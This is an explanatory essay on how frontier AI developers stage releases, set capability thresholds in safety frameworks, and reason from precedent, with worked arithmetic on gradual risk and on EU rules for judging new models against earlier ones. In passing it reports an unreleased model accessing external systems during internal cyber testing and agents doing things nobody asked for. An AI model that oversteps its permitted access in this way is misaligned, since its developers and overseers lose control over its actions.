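# Incremental AI Releases, Evaluation Thresholds and Precedent

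## How AI releases and evaluation thresholds work

A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general-purpose AI models, and they release new ones in quick succession. Anthropic alone presented a new most-capable model in April, June and September of 2026. Some of what a stronger model can do is dangerous in the wrong hands. For example, the skill of finding a flaw in a web browser helps its makers repair it, but also helps someone who wants to break in. Developers therefore test a new model before they release it, and most of the leading ones have published rules stating in advance what they will do if the tests reveal a dangerous ability. A company can instead judge by its last release, which is simpler. If it released a model in spring and saw nothing terrible happen, it can easily argue for releasing a slightly stronger one in summer.

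### Kinds of release

A release lets more people use a model, usually in stages. The first users are the developer's staff and the AI agents they run, which are models that use software tools to work through long tasks by themselves. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figure of about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering work inside the company at any one time in August 2026. The developer may then give chosen outside organisations limited access under agreed terms, and later open general access, where anyone can sign up. Some developers also publish the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it produces its output, for anyone to download.

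The stages differ in how much a developer can take back. If only its own staff use a model, the developer can shut it down but can't undo what the model has already done to the company's systems. Under limited and general access, the developer still controls the service, so it can tighten a filter, close an account or withdraw the model. For example, Anthropic suspended access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 12 June 2026 after a US export-control directive, according to a notice in Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5 — System Card*. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) dates their return to 1 July. Users keep whatever they made with a model before it was withdrawn, such as working attack code, but they can't use it to make more.

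Nobody can recall downloaded weights. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, point out that people can run and modify such models without any oversight by the original developer. Researchers have tried to make the harmful knowledge in them hard to restore, and others have reversed the treatment by further training on fewer than 100 examples. Theft has the same effect as publication, since a thief with the weights can run the model anywhere. That is why security for the weights is among the commonest elements of developers' safety rules, present in 11 of the 12 sets compared in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). (METR is a research organisation that evaluates AI models.)

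A developer can also release one set of weights at two levels of access simultaneously. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September model describes two versions. Claude Fable 5.1 is for general use and blocks certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser restrictions and is available only to vetted users. A release decision therefore covers the model, the people who may use it and the safeguards around it. Safeguards are measures that lower the risk from a capable model, such as training it to refuse harmful requests, filtering for misuse, restricting access and protecting the weights.

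### One model from training to system card

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, went through the usual sequence with some departures. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model sets out the steps. (A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model on its abilities, tests and safeguards.)

During training, Anthropic saved copies of the model, called snapshots, and tested several of them. It also kept a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, because testers can't measure an ability if the model refuses the question. Early results suggested that the model was unusually capable. For the first time, the company spent 24 hours reviewing a model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely, because it feared the model might damage internal systems. The model passed the review, and internal use began on 24 February, six weeks before the card came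 out.

Anthropic also ran its capability evaluations, which test what a model can do so that the developer can judge whether it has reached a threshold. For chemical and biological weapons, these included automated tests, sessions in which specialists tried to get dangerous help from the model and graded its responses, and trials measuring how far people progress with the model's help. Government bodies and other outside groups also tested the model. Anthropic's subject experts then wrote up the findings, gathered comments within the company and sent the material to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees compliance with the company's safety rules and makes the final decision.

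Anthropic found it hard to say with confidence whether the model had reached the threshold for known weapons, and applied the corresponding safeguards. These are mainly classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous content as the model runs. It concluded that the model had not reached the threshold for novel weapons.

Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers by itself, and Anthropic decided to give it only to partners that maintain important software, for defensive work. According to a footnote in the card, this decision did not stem from the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains its thresholds. Anthropic thus restricted the model based on a judgement made at the time, not a threshold. It had published version 3.0 of the policy on the day internal use of the model began, and Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic’s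 RSP v3.0* that the new version dropped the old one's references to cyber operations.

Similar people make the decision at other companies. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes a Safety Advisory Group of internal safety leaders that reviews the safeguards and recommends approval, more testing or stronger protection. OpenAI's leadership then makes the final decision. Pistillo and colleagues find that people still make these go/no-go decisions across the leading companies: scaling officers, chief scientists, chief executives and safety committees. Outside testers contribute evidence, but the company decides. Anthropic requires further approval in one case. It publishes a Risk Report on all its models every three to six months. Williams and Freund explain that the board and a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must approve the report if the company's case for going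 ahead relies partly on marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what other available models and tools already cause. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) lists clear decision authority among the things that the published rules of five leading developers sometimes lack.

### The if-then commitment

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability set in advance. If tests show that a model has reached one, the developer must put specified safeguards in place before releasing it. A developer's safety framework is its published policy stating its thresholds, its evaluations and what follows when a model reaches a threshold. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

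Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" level until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. At the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body to which these companies belong, splits the conditional into two tests in its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). A developer first asks whether the model has an ability that could enable extreme harm if the model were released without extra protection. If so, the developer asks whether the risk remaining after safeguards is low enough for deployment or further training. A model can therefore reach a capability threshold and go on sale the same week if adequate safeguards are ready.

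Tests seldom settle clearly whether a model has reached a threshold, so much depends on where the burden of proof lies. Ruling out a threshold means showing with evidence that a model has not reached it. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all put stronger safeguards on new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help somebody create a biological weapon, although nobody had shown that they would. OpenAI reasoned the same way about cyberattacks in August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model it had not yet released.

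What companies commit to do when a model crosses a threshold varies between companies and has changed over time. In December 2025, METR found capability thresholds in nine of twelve frameworks, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. Anthropic's original framework committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level, but version 3.0 removed that commitment. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI was preparing another version of its framework in August 2026, after an unreleased model had accessed external systems during internal cyber testing.

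### Where the frameworks came from

METR introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September. The British government was preparing an international summit on AI safety for 1 and 2 November, and its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* describes how the government had encouraged developers to publish their safety policies beforehand. OpenAI released a trial version of its Preparedness Framework late that year.

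At the next summit, in Seoul, the practice of a few companies became a shared commitment. Sixteen organisations from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), announced on 21 May. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the following summit, in France, and to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if no mitigation could keep the risk below the threshold. The commitments were voluntary, and companies could change their approaches if they explained the changes publicly.

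Four more companies signed later, bringing the total to twenty. Twelve of them have published a framework: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. In late 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six signatories that had published nothing comparable (01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI). IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had issued a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The number of signatories with a published framework was still twelve when Zhu collected every public version of these documents for *Silent Revision* (2026).

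A developer can have a framework that scores poorly. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria and gave them between 8% and 34%, with a median of 18%. Frameworks still matter more than they did in Seoul because, as Zhu explains, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and a California statute now both require developers to maintain or publish one. Anthropic still calls its policy voluntary in the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The policy's changelog lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026.

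### Precedent, and ten imaginary releases

A precedent is an earlier release decision treated as a reason to decide a similar case the same way. An AI company can follow one without citing it as a lawyer would, by comparing a new model with an earlier one. In September 2026, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 had not reached the threshold for automated research "for the same reasons" as Mythos 5. Precedent can also keep precautions in place, as when Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 the restrictions on biology research that it had chosen for Mythos 5.

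Suppose a developer releases ten models, and each scores ten points more than the last on some test of dangerous ability: 10 for Model 1, 20 for Model 2, and so on up to 100. Before the series begins, the developer sets a threshold at 70. Models 1 to 5 go out and no disaster follows. From then on, anyone who argues from the previous release can say of every model that it is only ten points beyond one that proved harmless. The argument is as good for Model 10 as it was for Model 2, and it never mentions 70. The threshold is there to make the developer compare each model with a fixed point as well as with its predecessor. (Developers defend releasing in small steps, a policy known as iterative deployment, on the ground that they and society learn from each one.)

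Now let the test be imprecise, so that a model's true ability may lie up to 12 points either side of its score.

| Model | Score | Possible true ability | Can the developer rule out 70? | Has it shown that the model reached 70? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 38 to 62 | Yes | No |
| 6 | 60 | 48 to 72 | No | No |
| 7 | 70 | 58 to 82 | No | No |
| 8 | 80 | 68 to 92 | No | No |
| 9 | 90 | 78 to 102 | No | Yes |

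Using the same threshold and the same test, a developer that acts when it can no longer rule out that a model has crossed the threshold will act at Model 6, while one that waits for proof will act at Model 9. That leaves three releases over which honest people can disagree, and for each of them a developer can cite the previous release as an argument for going ahead.

A threshold holds if the developer does what it said it would do when a model reaches the threshold, or when the developer can no longer rule that out, even though it has a precedent for carrying on as before.

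A threshold may stop a release, either permanently or until the safeguards are ready. A withheld release counts as an example of this only if the threshold caused the decision. Anthropic's decision to keep Mythos Preview from the general public does not count, because its framework did not require it. The decision is evidence only that a developer can hold back a release.

A threshold may also change the conditions of a release. Anthropic treats Fable 5.1 as having reached its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, and made the model generally available with classifiers, a bug bounty and protection for its weights. Anthropic has still kept to the threshold as long as the safeguards are the ones it promised and they work. It writes that where the safeguards are already in place, it may spend less time on whether a model has crossed the threshold. The safety of each later release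 then depends on whether the safeguards keep pace with the model.

The developer may also change the threshold, by rewriting either the level of ability or the consequence of reaching it. In April 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that, on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already gave the "significant help" described in its threshold for novel weapons. It thought this reading missed the actual danger and expected to revise the text. By September it was judging Mythos 5.1 against new wording, under which the test is whether a model can stand in for scarce human experts. Such a change may well fix a badly written threshold. But being able to revise thresholds would also let the imaginary developer raise its threshold from 70 to 90 when Model 7 is ready, release Models 7 and 8 under the old conditions, and report truthfully that neither had reached the threshold in force.

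## How small steps add up, and the case for taking them

### Evidence, consistency and expectation

Suppose the imaginary developer with its threshold at 70 has released Models 1 to 5 and is meeting to decide on Model 6. An engineer says that five models have been released and nothing terrible has happened, so a sixth is probably safe too. A product manager argues that Model 6 differs only slightly from Model 5, and that the company should treat similar cases the same way. The head of sales adds that customers have planned around a summer release and will go to a competitor if it is delayed.

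They all appeal to precedent, but in different ways. The engineer treats the earlier releases as evidence about risk. The product manager wants consistency, and could have made the same argument the day after Model 5 came out, before anyone had learned anything from it. The head of sales is describing an expectation, which makes it harder for the company to stop but isn't evidence about whether Model 6 is dangerous.

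The engineer is wrong if Model 6 can do something the earlier models couldn't, or if harm takes longer to appear than the time between releases. The product manager is wrong if any difference matters, even a small one. The head of sales won't be satisfied by any fact about the model, but the company could have told customers in advance what would delay a release.

Volokh (2003), in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, studies how one law or court ruling can make a later one more likely, and describes a counterpart to each argument. The engineer's argument resembles a mistake voters make about new laws. Crime may fall after a gun law because the population has changed, but voters who credit the law will then support a stricter one. Volokh suggests asking whether something else could have produced the good result, whether the measurements leave out some of the law's harms, and whether the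 people evaluating the law want it to succeed. The same questions apply to an AI release, where the developer that counts the incidents also sells the model. A few months without incidents may mean that the model is harmless, but they may also mean that classifiers caught the attempts at misuse, or that criminals hadn't yet worked out what the model could do.

The product manager's argument resembles legal precedent. A court has to give a reason for its decision, and that reason may apply to other cases. If judges allow a ban on racial slurs because slurs add little to political debate, the same reason would support bans on profanity or flag burning. Advocates of the first ban can avoid this by offering a narrower reason. A developer can do the same. If it records that it released Model 5 because skilled testers couldn't get past the safeguards, that reason covers Model 6 only if testers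 fail again. Recording that Model 5 was only slightly stronger than Model 4 would instead give the developer a reason to release every later model in the series.

Expectation takes effect by changing how many people have something to lose. Volokh imagines a country where half the voters own guns. Among owners, 80% oppose a handgun ban, while 75% of the other voters favour one, so the ban loses by 52.5% to 47.5%. Then a law requiring expensive training reduces gun owners to 40% of voters. The ban now wins by 53% to 47%, though opinion within each group hasn't changed. Similarly, each AI release adds people whose work depends on the models and who have a reason to want the next one.

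### The arithmetic of a relative rule

A relative rule limits how much riskier each model may be than the one before it. Suppose the limit is 10% and, for now, that we can measure risk precisely. After *n* steps, the rule allows risk to reach 1.1ⁿ times its starting level.

| Steps taken | Risk, as a multiple of the start | Does the 10% rule allow it? | Does a fixed limit of twice the start allow it? |
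|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | Yes | Yes |
| 7 | 1.9 | Yes | Yes |
| 8 | 2.1 | Yes | No |
| 12 | 3.1 | Yes | No |
| 24 | 9.8 | Yes | No |

A developer that releases a model every quarter would take 24 steps in six years, and one that releases every month would take them in two. The 10% rule allows all 24 steps, but the fixed limit blocks the eighth, even though that step is proportionally no bigger than the seventh.

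Under the fixed limit, smaller steps only delay the point at which a release is blocked. If each step raises the risk by 5%, the fifteenth is blocked, and if each raises it by 20%, the fourth is. Under the relative rule, however, a developer can always double the risk by splitting the increase into eight steps of about 9%. If the rule instead allowed an increase of 10% a year, however many models the developer released, the risk would stay below double for seven years, but it would still have no ceiling.

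These figures count only the newest model, but older models often stay in use. If all thirteen models were still in use after 12 steps, and their risks simply added up, the total would be about 24.5 times the risk of the first model alone. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) expect the most likely insidious harms to come from the cumulative effect of AI systems working in critical areas of life. They mention unchecked automation of jobs and large-scale discrimination, either of which could happen without any single release being responsible.

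Real tests are also imprecise, which makes small steps harder to see. If scores can be off by up to 12 points either way, the possible ranges of neighbouring models overlap, so the test can't prove that Model 7 is stronger than Model 6. A reviewer who asked only whether each new model was demonstrably more dangerous than the last would answer "no" nine times in a row, while the score rose from 10 to 100.

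### Heaps and slippery slopes

The sorites paradox, an ancient puzzle named after the Greek word for heap, has the same form. A million grains of sand make a heap, and taking one grain from a heap still leaves a heap. Anyone who accepts both statements and keeps removing grains must eventually call a single grain a heap. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox*, such a paradox requires a series whose neighbouring members differ slightly or not noticeably, and a word that is true of the first member and false of the last. "Safe enough to release" is a vague term of the kind philosophers call "tolerant", because a small difference never seems enough to stop it applying.

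*The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent* (Rizzo and Whitman, 2003) shows how the paradox can affect decisions in any system that follows precedent. It places cases on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the clearest case for taking some action and 0 the clearest case against. Two cases count as similar if they are less than 0.1 apart. A case at 0.95 comes up, and the decision-maker rightly acts. The next is at 0.9, which is similar, so the decision-maker acts again, and then at 0.85, 0.8 and so on down to 0.1, where acting is plainly wrong. The mistake is to assume that because each case is similar to the one before it, the last must be similar to the first. People miss this because comparing each case with distant ones takes effort, while the latest precedent is always available.

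Precedent can make a developer too cautious or too bold, depending on the first decisions. If those are refusals, the same reasoning leads the developer to refuse cases that anyone would have approved on their merits.

One remedy is to draw a line and accept that it is arbitrary. A fixed voting age of eighteen, for example, spares officials from judging the maturity of each seventeen-year-old. Rizzo and Whitman warn that the slide can start again when somebody questions the line. In their example, a rule allows the execution of murderers with an IQ of 71 or more, and a prosecutor may ask why 70 isn't high enough, and then why 69 isn't. The voting age in the United States is protected from this because it is in the Constitution, which is very hard to amend, but a developer's own capability threshold has no such protection.

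Frederick Schauer's *Slippery Slopes* (1985) supplied the usual terms for discussing slippery-slope arguments. The instant case is the decision to be made now, and the danger case is the feared later one. By the definition that Rizzo and Whitman quote, someone making a slippery-slope argument concedes that the instant case looks harmless and differs from the danger case, but predicts that allowing the instant case will make the danger case more likely. For the imaginary developer, Model 6 is the instant case and Model 10 is the danger case.

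Of the mechanisms Volokh describes, tolerance of small changes best fits a series of releases. People have limited time for public questions and focus on the big ones. They often leave small changes to experts or institutions they generally trust. Journalists prefer a new story to the sixth or seventh step in an old one, and anyone who fights hard over a minor change risks looking like an extremist. A series of releases can therefore reach Model 10 without anyone being persuaded that it is safe, if objecting at each step seems like more trouble than the step is worth.

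### When slippery-slope arguments fail

Slippery slope arguments have a poor reputation, partly because they are easy to make. LaFollette (2005), in *Living on a Slippery Slope*, argues that they sound convincing even when the details are vague or missing, and that a better argument can usually capture whatever is right in them.

Rizzo and Whitman list three objections. If Model 10 will be a bad release, the developer can refuse to release it, since its future managers can decide for themselves. If releasing Model 6 will lead to a bad outcome, that outcome should already count against releasing Model 6, which then shouldn't look attractive. And if people in two years are happy to release Model 10, they may know something that people today don't.

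Volokh replies to the first objection that a majority may still be able to stop the later decision but no longer want to. The second objection depends on people foreseeing where their decisions lead, which they often don't. Volokh accepts that slippery slopes are unlikely among fully rational people with unlimited time and orderly preferences.

The third objection is the most serious for AI. A change of mind about Model 10 may come from learning or from habituation, and the two can look alike. Volokh's example is a market in human organs. People who oppose a broad market might change their minds after seeing a limited one work well, and they will disagree about whether this is learning or desensitisation. Somebody who opposes the later step can still reasonably support the first, provided they doubt their judgement of the later one and expect to be persuaded by whatever persuades the others.

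The argument against Model 6 therefore fails if the developer has a fixed limit that it will actually apply, because the slide then stops at 70. It also fails if its proponent can't explain how releasing Model 6 would lead to releasing Model 10, or if Model 10 turns out to be safe. A series of small changes can even provoke more resistance than one large change. Volokh points out that supporters of higher taxes might find it easier to win one fight over a rise from 20% to 40% than ten fights over two percentage points each.

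Refusing may have the same result as agreeing, or a worse one. A developer that holds back Model 6 may still build Models 7 to 10, and may then release Model 10 to a public that has seen none of Models 6 to 9.

### What thirty quiet releases prove

Suppose a developer has released 30 models without a disaster. If each had carried a 10% chance of causing one, the chance of getting through all 30 would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. That is low enough to reject a 10% risk per release at the usual 95% confidence level. But if each had carried a 5% chance, the developer would still have had a 21% chance of a clean record, so the record doesn't rule out a 5% risk.

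Under the statistical rule of three, if an event hasn't happened in *n* independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its chance per trial is about 3/*n*. For 30 releases without a disaster, that is 10% (the exact figure is 9.5%). A developer would need about 300 such releases to bring the bound down to 1%, and about 3,000 to bring it down to 0.1%.

The true chance may be far lower than this upper bound. Laplace's rule of succession estimates it by adding one imaginary disaster and one imaginary quiet release to the record. After 30 quiet releases, this puts the chance of a disaster at the next one at 1 in 32, or about 3%. But the rule assumes complete ignorance at the start, which means even odds of disaster at the first release. That is far too high for a model that could barely write a paragraph. Thirty quiet releases are too few to show that the risk is one in a million, so anyone who believes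 it is must be relying on something else, such as tests of what the model can do or knowledge of its safeguards.

Both calculations assume that every release carries the same risk, although new models are built to do more. If the risk instead grows by 10% with each release, as the relative rule allows, the same 30 quiet releases leave an upper bound of about 29% on the risk from the thirty-first. The bound is much higher because most of the record comes from early models, which were unlikely to cause a disaster anyway. The latest releases are the best evidence about the next one, but they have also had the least time to go wrong. If harm typically takes a year to appear and a new model comes out every ten weeks, the five newest models have not been out long enough for harm to be likely to show.

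A developer can learn much more from small events than from large ones, because there are more of them. Blocked requests, closed accounts, successful attempts to bypass a filter and agents that do something nobody asked for happen often enough for the developer to count them and see whether they are becoming more common or more serious. The developer can observe many of them only after people start using the model.

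### The case for gradual release

OpenAI has made this argument for years. *Lessons Learned on Language Model Safety and Misuse* (2022) describes what the company found after it opened access to GPT-3, an earlier text model. OpenAI had worried most about disinformation campaigns, but the misuse it found included spam promoting dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies, some of which it hadn't anticipated or hadn't expected to be so common. More testing before release would probably have stayed focused on disinformation instead of these misuses.

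*Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023) extends the argument from the company to society. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work.) OpenAI argued that a gradual transition, unlike a sudden one, gives people and institutions time to understand the technology, adapt the economy and write regulations. For example, schools could adjust to a model that writes passable essays before one arrived that writes excellent ones.

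Secrecy doesn't stop development, so withholding models can produce the sudden change that the policy is meant to avoid. In the earlier example, each of the developer's models carries 10% more risk than the last. If the developer releases every model, the public faces a 10% increase each time. If it takes twelve steps privately and then releases the result, the public faces 3.1 times the original risk in a single day, with defences built for the original model. The company's own staff will also have had the stronger models all along, which gives them an advantage over everyone else and leaves outsiders unable to check how the models behave.

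OpenAI had already tried a staged release with GPT-2, which it announced in February 2019. In *Better Language Models and Their Implications* (2019), it said it would publish only a small version for the time being, because people might use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others or automate abuse. The small version had 124 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model's weights, and the full one had 1.5 billion. OpenAI published a version with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November.

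OpenAI learned a good deal in those nine months. *GPT-2: 1.5B Release* (2019) reports that people surveyed by Cornell University researchers rated the credibility of the May version's writing at 6.07 out of 10, the August version's at 6.72 and the full model's at 6.91. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies found that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text, which the company didn't consider accurate enough to rely on alone. The company had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

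OpenAI also learned how little time a developer may gain by waiting. In August 2019, two young researchers, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own replica of the full GPT-2 model, made with about $50,000 worth of computing. In *How We Think About Safety and Alignment* (2025), OpenAI described its caution over GPT-2 as outsized relative to what the model could do, and traced this to its old belief that AGI would arrive in one leap. It now saw AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and thought the way to make the next system safe was to learn from the current one.

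GPT-2 is good evidence that a developer can learn from staged release, but weaker evidence about a series with no known end. One reason OpenAI gave for publishing the full model was that its credibility score was only 0.19 points higher than the August version's. It was 0.84 points higher than the May version's. Measuring from the August version did little harm, because OpenAI had built the largest version before it published the smallest and knew where the series would stop. A developer releasing Model 6 doesn't yet know what Model 10 will be able to do.

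The case for small steps also doesn't settle how far to go. It is a reason to move from 60 to 70 rather than jump from 10 to 70, but not a reason to continue to 100 or to stop before it. A developer can therefore support both gradual release and fixed thresholds. OpenAI (2023) did so in the trial version of its Preparedness Framework, where it credited iterative deployment with improving its safety work. Under the framework, the company could deploy only models whose risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and could continue developing only those at "high" or lower. These limits applied however small the step from the previous model.

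Gradual release also has to leave time for learning. If the developer finishes Model 7 before anyone has studied how people use Model 6, the steps are still small for the public, but the developer learns little from each before taking the next. A developer that treats each release as an experiment should also be able to say beforehand what result would make it hold back the next model. If no result would, the release may still be useful to customers, but it isn't a test of whether to continue.

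### How large the steps have been

The stages of GPT-2 came out about three months apart. Anthropic released its top models of 2026 at a similar pace, but each was a new model, not a larger version of one it had already finished. Google DeepMind moved faster in the autumn. The model it released on 18 November was its fourth in seven weeks, according to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Three weeks earlier, Gemini 4 Carbon had scored nine points more than its predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon, on the company's index of general ability.

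Such an index combines many tests into one number, so it can rise steadily while one dangerous skill improves sharply. Because abilities in different fields don't necessarily improve at the same rate, OpenAI's 2023 framework required action when the risk rose in any single category.

Claude Mythos Preview is the clearest recent example of a leap in one skill. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found that the model was about seven months ahead of trend in exploiting software flaws, while the practical gain in finding them was unclear. On the earlier trend, the same skill at exploiting flaws would have arrived around November instead of April. Anthropic releases a new top model every two or three months, so this lead is worth roughly three releases of progress beyond what the trend predicted.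 The model's predecessor was a much weaker attacker, so its public behavior was a poor basis for judging Mythos Preview.

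## When a new model is judged by an earlier one

Developers can't test every model from scratch. Between main releases, they put out smaller versions, faster versions and updates, most of which resemble something they have already tested. Testing rules therefore define when developers may rely on the results of an earlier model, called the reference model, for a new one. A good definition requires new tests after a jump like Mythos Preview's, and after many small steps that add up to a jump of that size.

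### What triggers a new assessment

Under its October 2024 policy, Anthropic gave each new model a preliminary assessment to see whether it was "notably more capable" than the last model to have gone through a comprehensive one. A model counted as notably more capable if its results on automated tests in risky fields had improved by at least as much as a fourfold increase in effective compute would bring. Effective compute combines the computation spent on training with improvements in method, so a developer that doubles its computation and makes its methods twice as efficient has quadrupled it. A model also counted once it had accumulated six months' worth of further training and other improvements, which Anthropic measured by time because it had no way to measure their effect. A model below both limits needed no further testing unless the Responsible Scaling Officer ordered a comprehensive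 assessment.

Suppose each new model has 1.5 times the effective compute of the last. Measured from the last comprehensively assessed model, the first is at 1.5 times, the second at 2.25, the third at 3.4 and the fourth at 5.1. The fourth is over the fourfold limit, so it gets a comprehensive assessment and becomes the new reference model. If Anthropic had compared each model with its immediate predecessor, none would have reached the limit. Resetting the reference model did little harm, because the comprehensive assessment tested whether the new model was far enough below the capability thresholds, regardless of the earlier model.

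The six-month limit may have mattered more than the fourfold threshold for effective compute. Anthropic's July 2026 policy gives the example of a year in which effective compute grows ninefold. At that rate, a fourfold increase takes about seven and a half months, so the six-month limit would have applied first.

The 2026 versions of the policy have no such numbers. In February, Anthropic committed to publishing a discussion of any newly deployed model that was "significantly more capable" than those in its most recent Risk Report. By July, it was comparing new models with every model whose risks it had publicly analysed, in a Risk Report, a system card or elsewhere. The relevant risks are chemical and biological weapons, automated research, and models that act against people's intentions in high-stakes settings.

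Under the February wording, the reference models stayed the same until the next Risk Report, so small improvements between reports added up. Under the July wording, every system card with a risk analysis supplies a new reference. If Anthropic published some risk analysis for each of three models, and each was slightly stronger than the last, it could avoid triggering the requirement for a new analysis even if the third was far stronger than the first. The policy doesn't specify how thorough the published analyses must be. Even the conclusion about automated research that Anthropic carried over from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1 would arguably count, and the next model would then be compared only with Mythos 5.1. The Risk Report limits this problem because it must estimate the risk that remains after safeguards, not just the change since the last model.

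OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 instead covers any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold, unless an existing report on safeguards already deals with the risk. This includes every frontier model the company plans to release, as well as old models offered on new terms, for example if OpenAI publishes the weights or lets customers train the model further. OpenAI runs automated tests on every covered model, and decides beforehand what score suggests that a model may have reached a threshold. The Safety Advisory Group can then ask for slower work by human experts.

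OpenAI treats derivatives more lightly. If a model didn't cross the High threshold, the company ordinarily adds no safety measures for versions distilled, fine-tuned or quantised from it. (Distilling trains a small model to imitate a larger one, fine-tuning trains a finished model further, and quantising stores the weights less precisely.) The framework applies again to incremental updates and distilled models if they show "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". But a developer has to run at least some tests to notice an unexpected increase.

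### The European rule for similar models

The most detailed rule of this kind is in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, published in July 2025 as part of the code of practice that companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Commission says the chapter is relevant only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models. Its drafters assumed there would be 5 to 15 such companies.

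The chapter lets a developer treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" relative to a "safe reference model". The developer makes the comparison separately for each systemic risk, the code's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. A model may therefore qualify as similarly safe or safer on cyberattack risk but not on biological weapons risk.

To serve as a reference, an earlier model must have completed the full risk assessment with an acceptable result, and the EU's AI Office must have received the report on it. A model that was on the market before the chapter came out is exempt from both requirements. The developer must also know the reference model well, including its architecture, abilities, tendencies and safeguards. The chapter assumes that developers know their own models this well. It assumes the same about a rival's model only if the developer has everything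 it would need to do its own assessment of that model, including the weights. There must also be no other reasonable grounds to think that the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

The new model must then resemble the reference. The developer must foresee no materially different way for the harm to come about. It must run quick benchmarks of general ability and the dangerous skill in question, and the new model must score no higher than the reference on any of them, apart from a negligible margin of error, though the developer may disregard minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. The developer must also know of no other difference that could reasonably be expected to raise the risk materially, and it must allow for measurement errors and gaps in its information.

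A model that qualifies escapes several duties:

| Duty | For a "similarly safe or safer" model |
|---|---|
| Evaluation by independent outsiders before release | Falls away |
| Free access for independent evaluators after release | Falls away |
| New report to the AI Office at least every six months, for the most capable models | Falls away if the model qualifies for every risk identified |
| Public summary of the report | Falls away |
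| The developer's own risk assessment | Remains, but needn't repeat parts that are still valid |
| First report to the AI Office | Remains, and must justify the comparison |

The loss of outside evaluation matters most, because the developer's own staff then choose the reference model, run the benchmarks and decide whether the two models are alike. The AI Office sees only their written justification.

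A reference model can also lose its status, for instance if an incident shows that its risks were unacceptable. The developer then has six months to find another reference for the models that depended on it, or to complete everything the developer skipped for those models. It doesn't have to withdraw them in the meantime unless their own risks have become unacceptable.

### How a chain forms

Suppose a developer has fully assessed model A, which scores 50 on a test of dangerous ability. The capability threshold is again 70, and the developer treats a difference of up to two points as minor. It compares model B with A, C with B, and so on through model Z.

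| Model | Score | Points above the previous model | Points above A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | – | – |
| B | 52 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 54 | 2 | 4 |
| K | 70 | 2 | 20 |

Each of the ten models after A qualifies as similar to the one before it, so K reaches the threshold even though the developer has fully assessed no model since A. If only a fully assessed model can serve as a reference, B still qualifies, but C is four points above A and needs a full assessment. If C passes, it can serve as the reference for D but not for E. The developer therefore fully assesses every second model, including K, and discovers that K has reached 70.

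A chain of comparisons can form only if the rules allow small increases and allow a reference model that was itself cleared by comparison. Anthropic's 2024 rule allowed small increases but not such reference models, since it measured every model from the last comprehensive assessment. OpenAI's exemption likewise depends on a parent model that the company has already judged to be below the High threshold.

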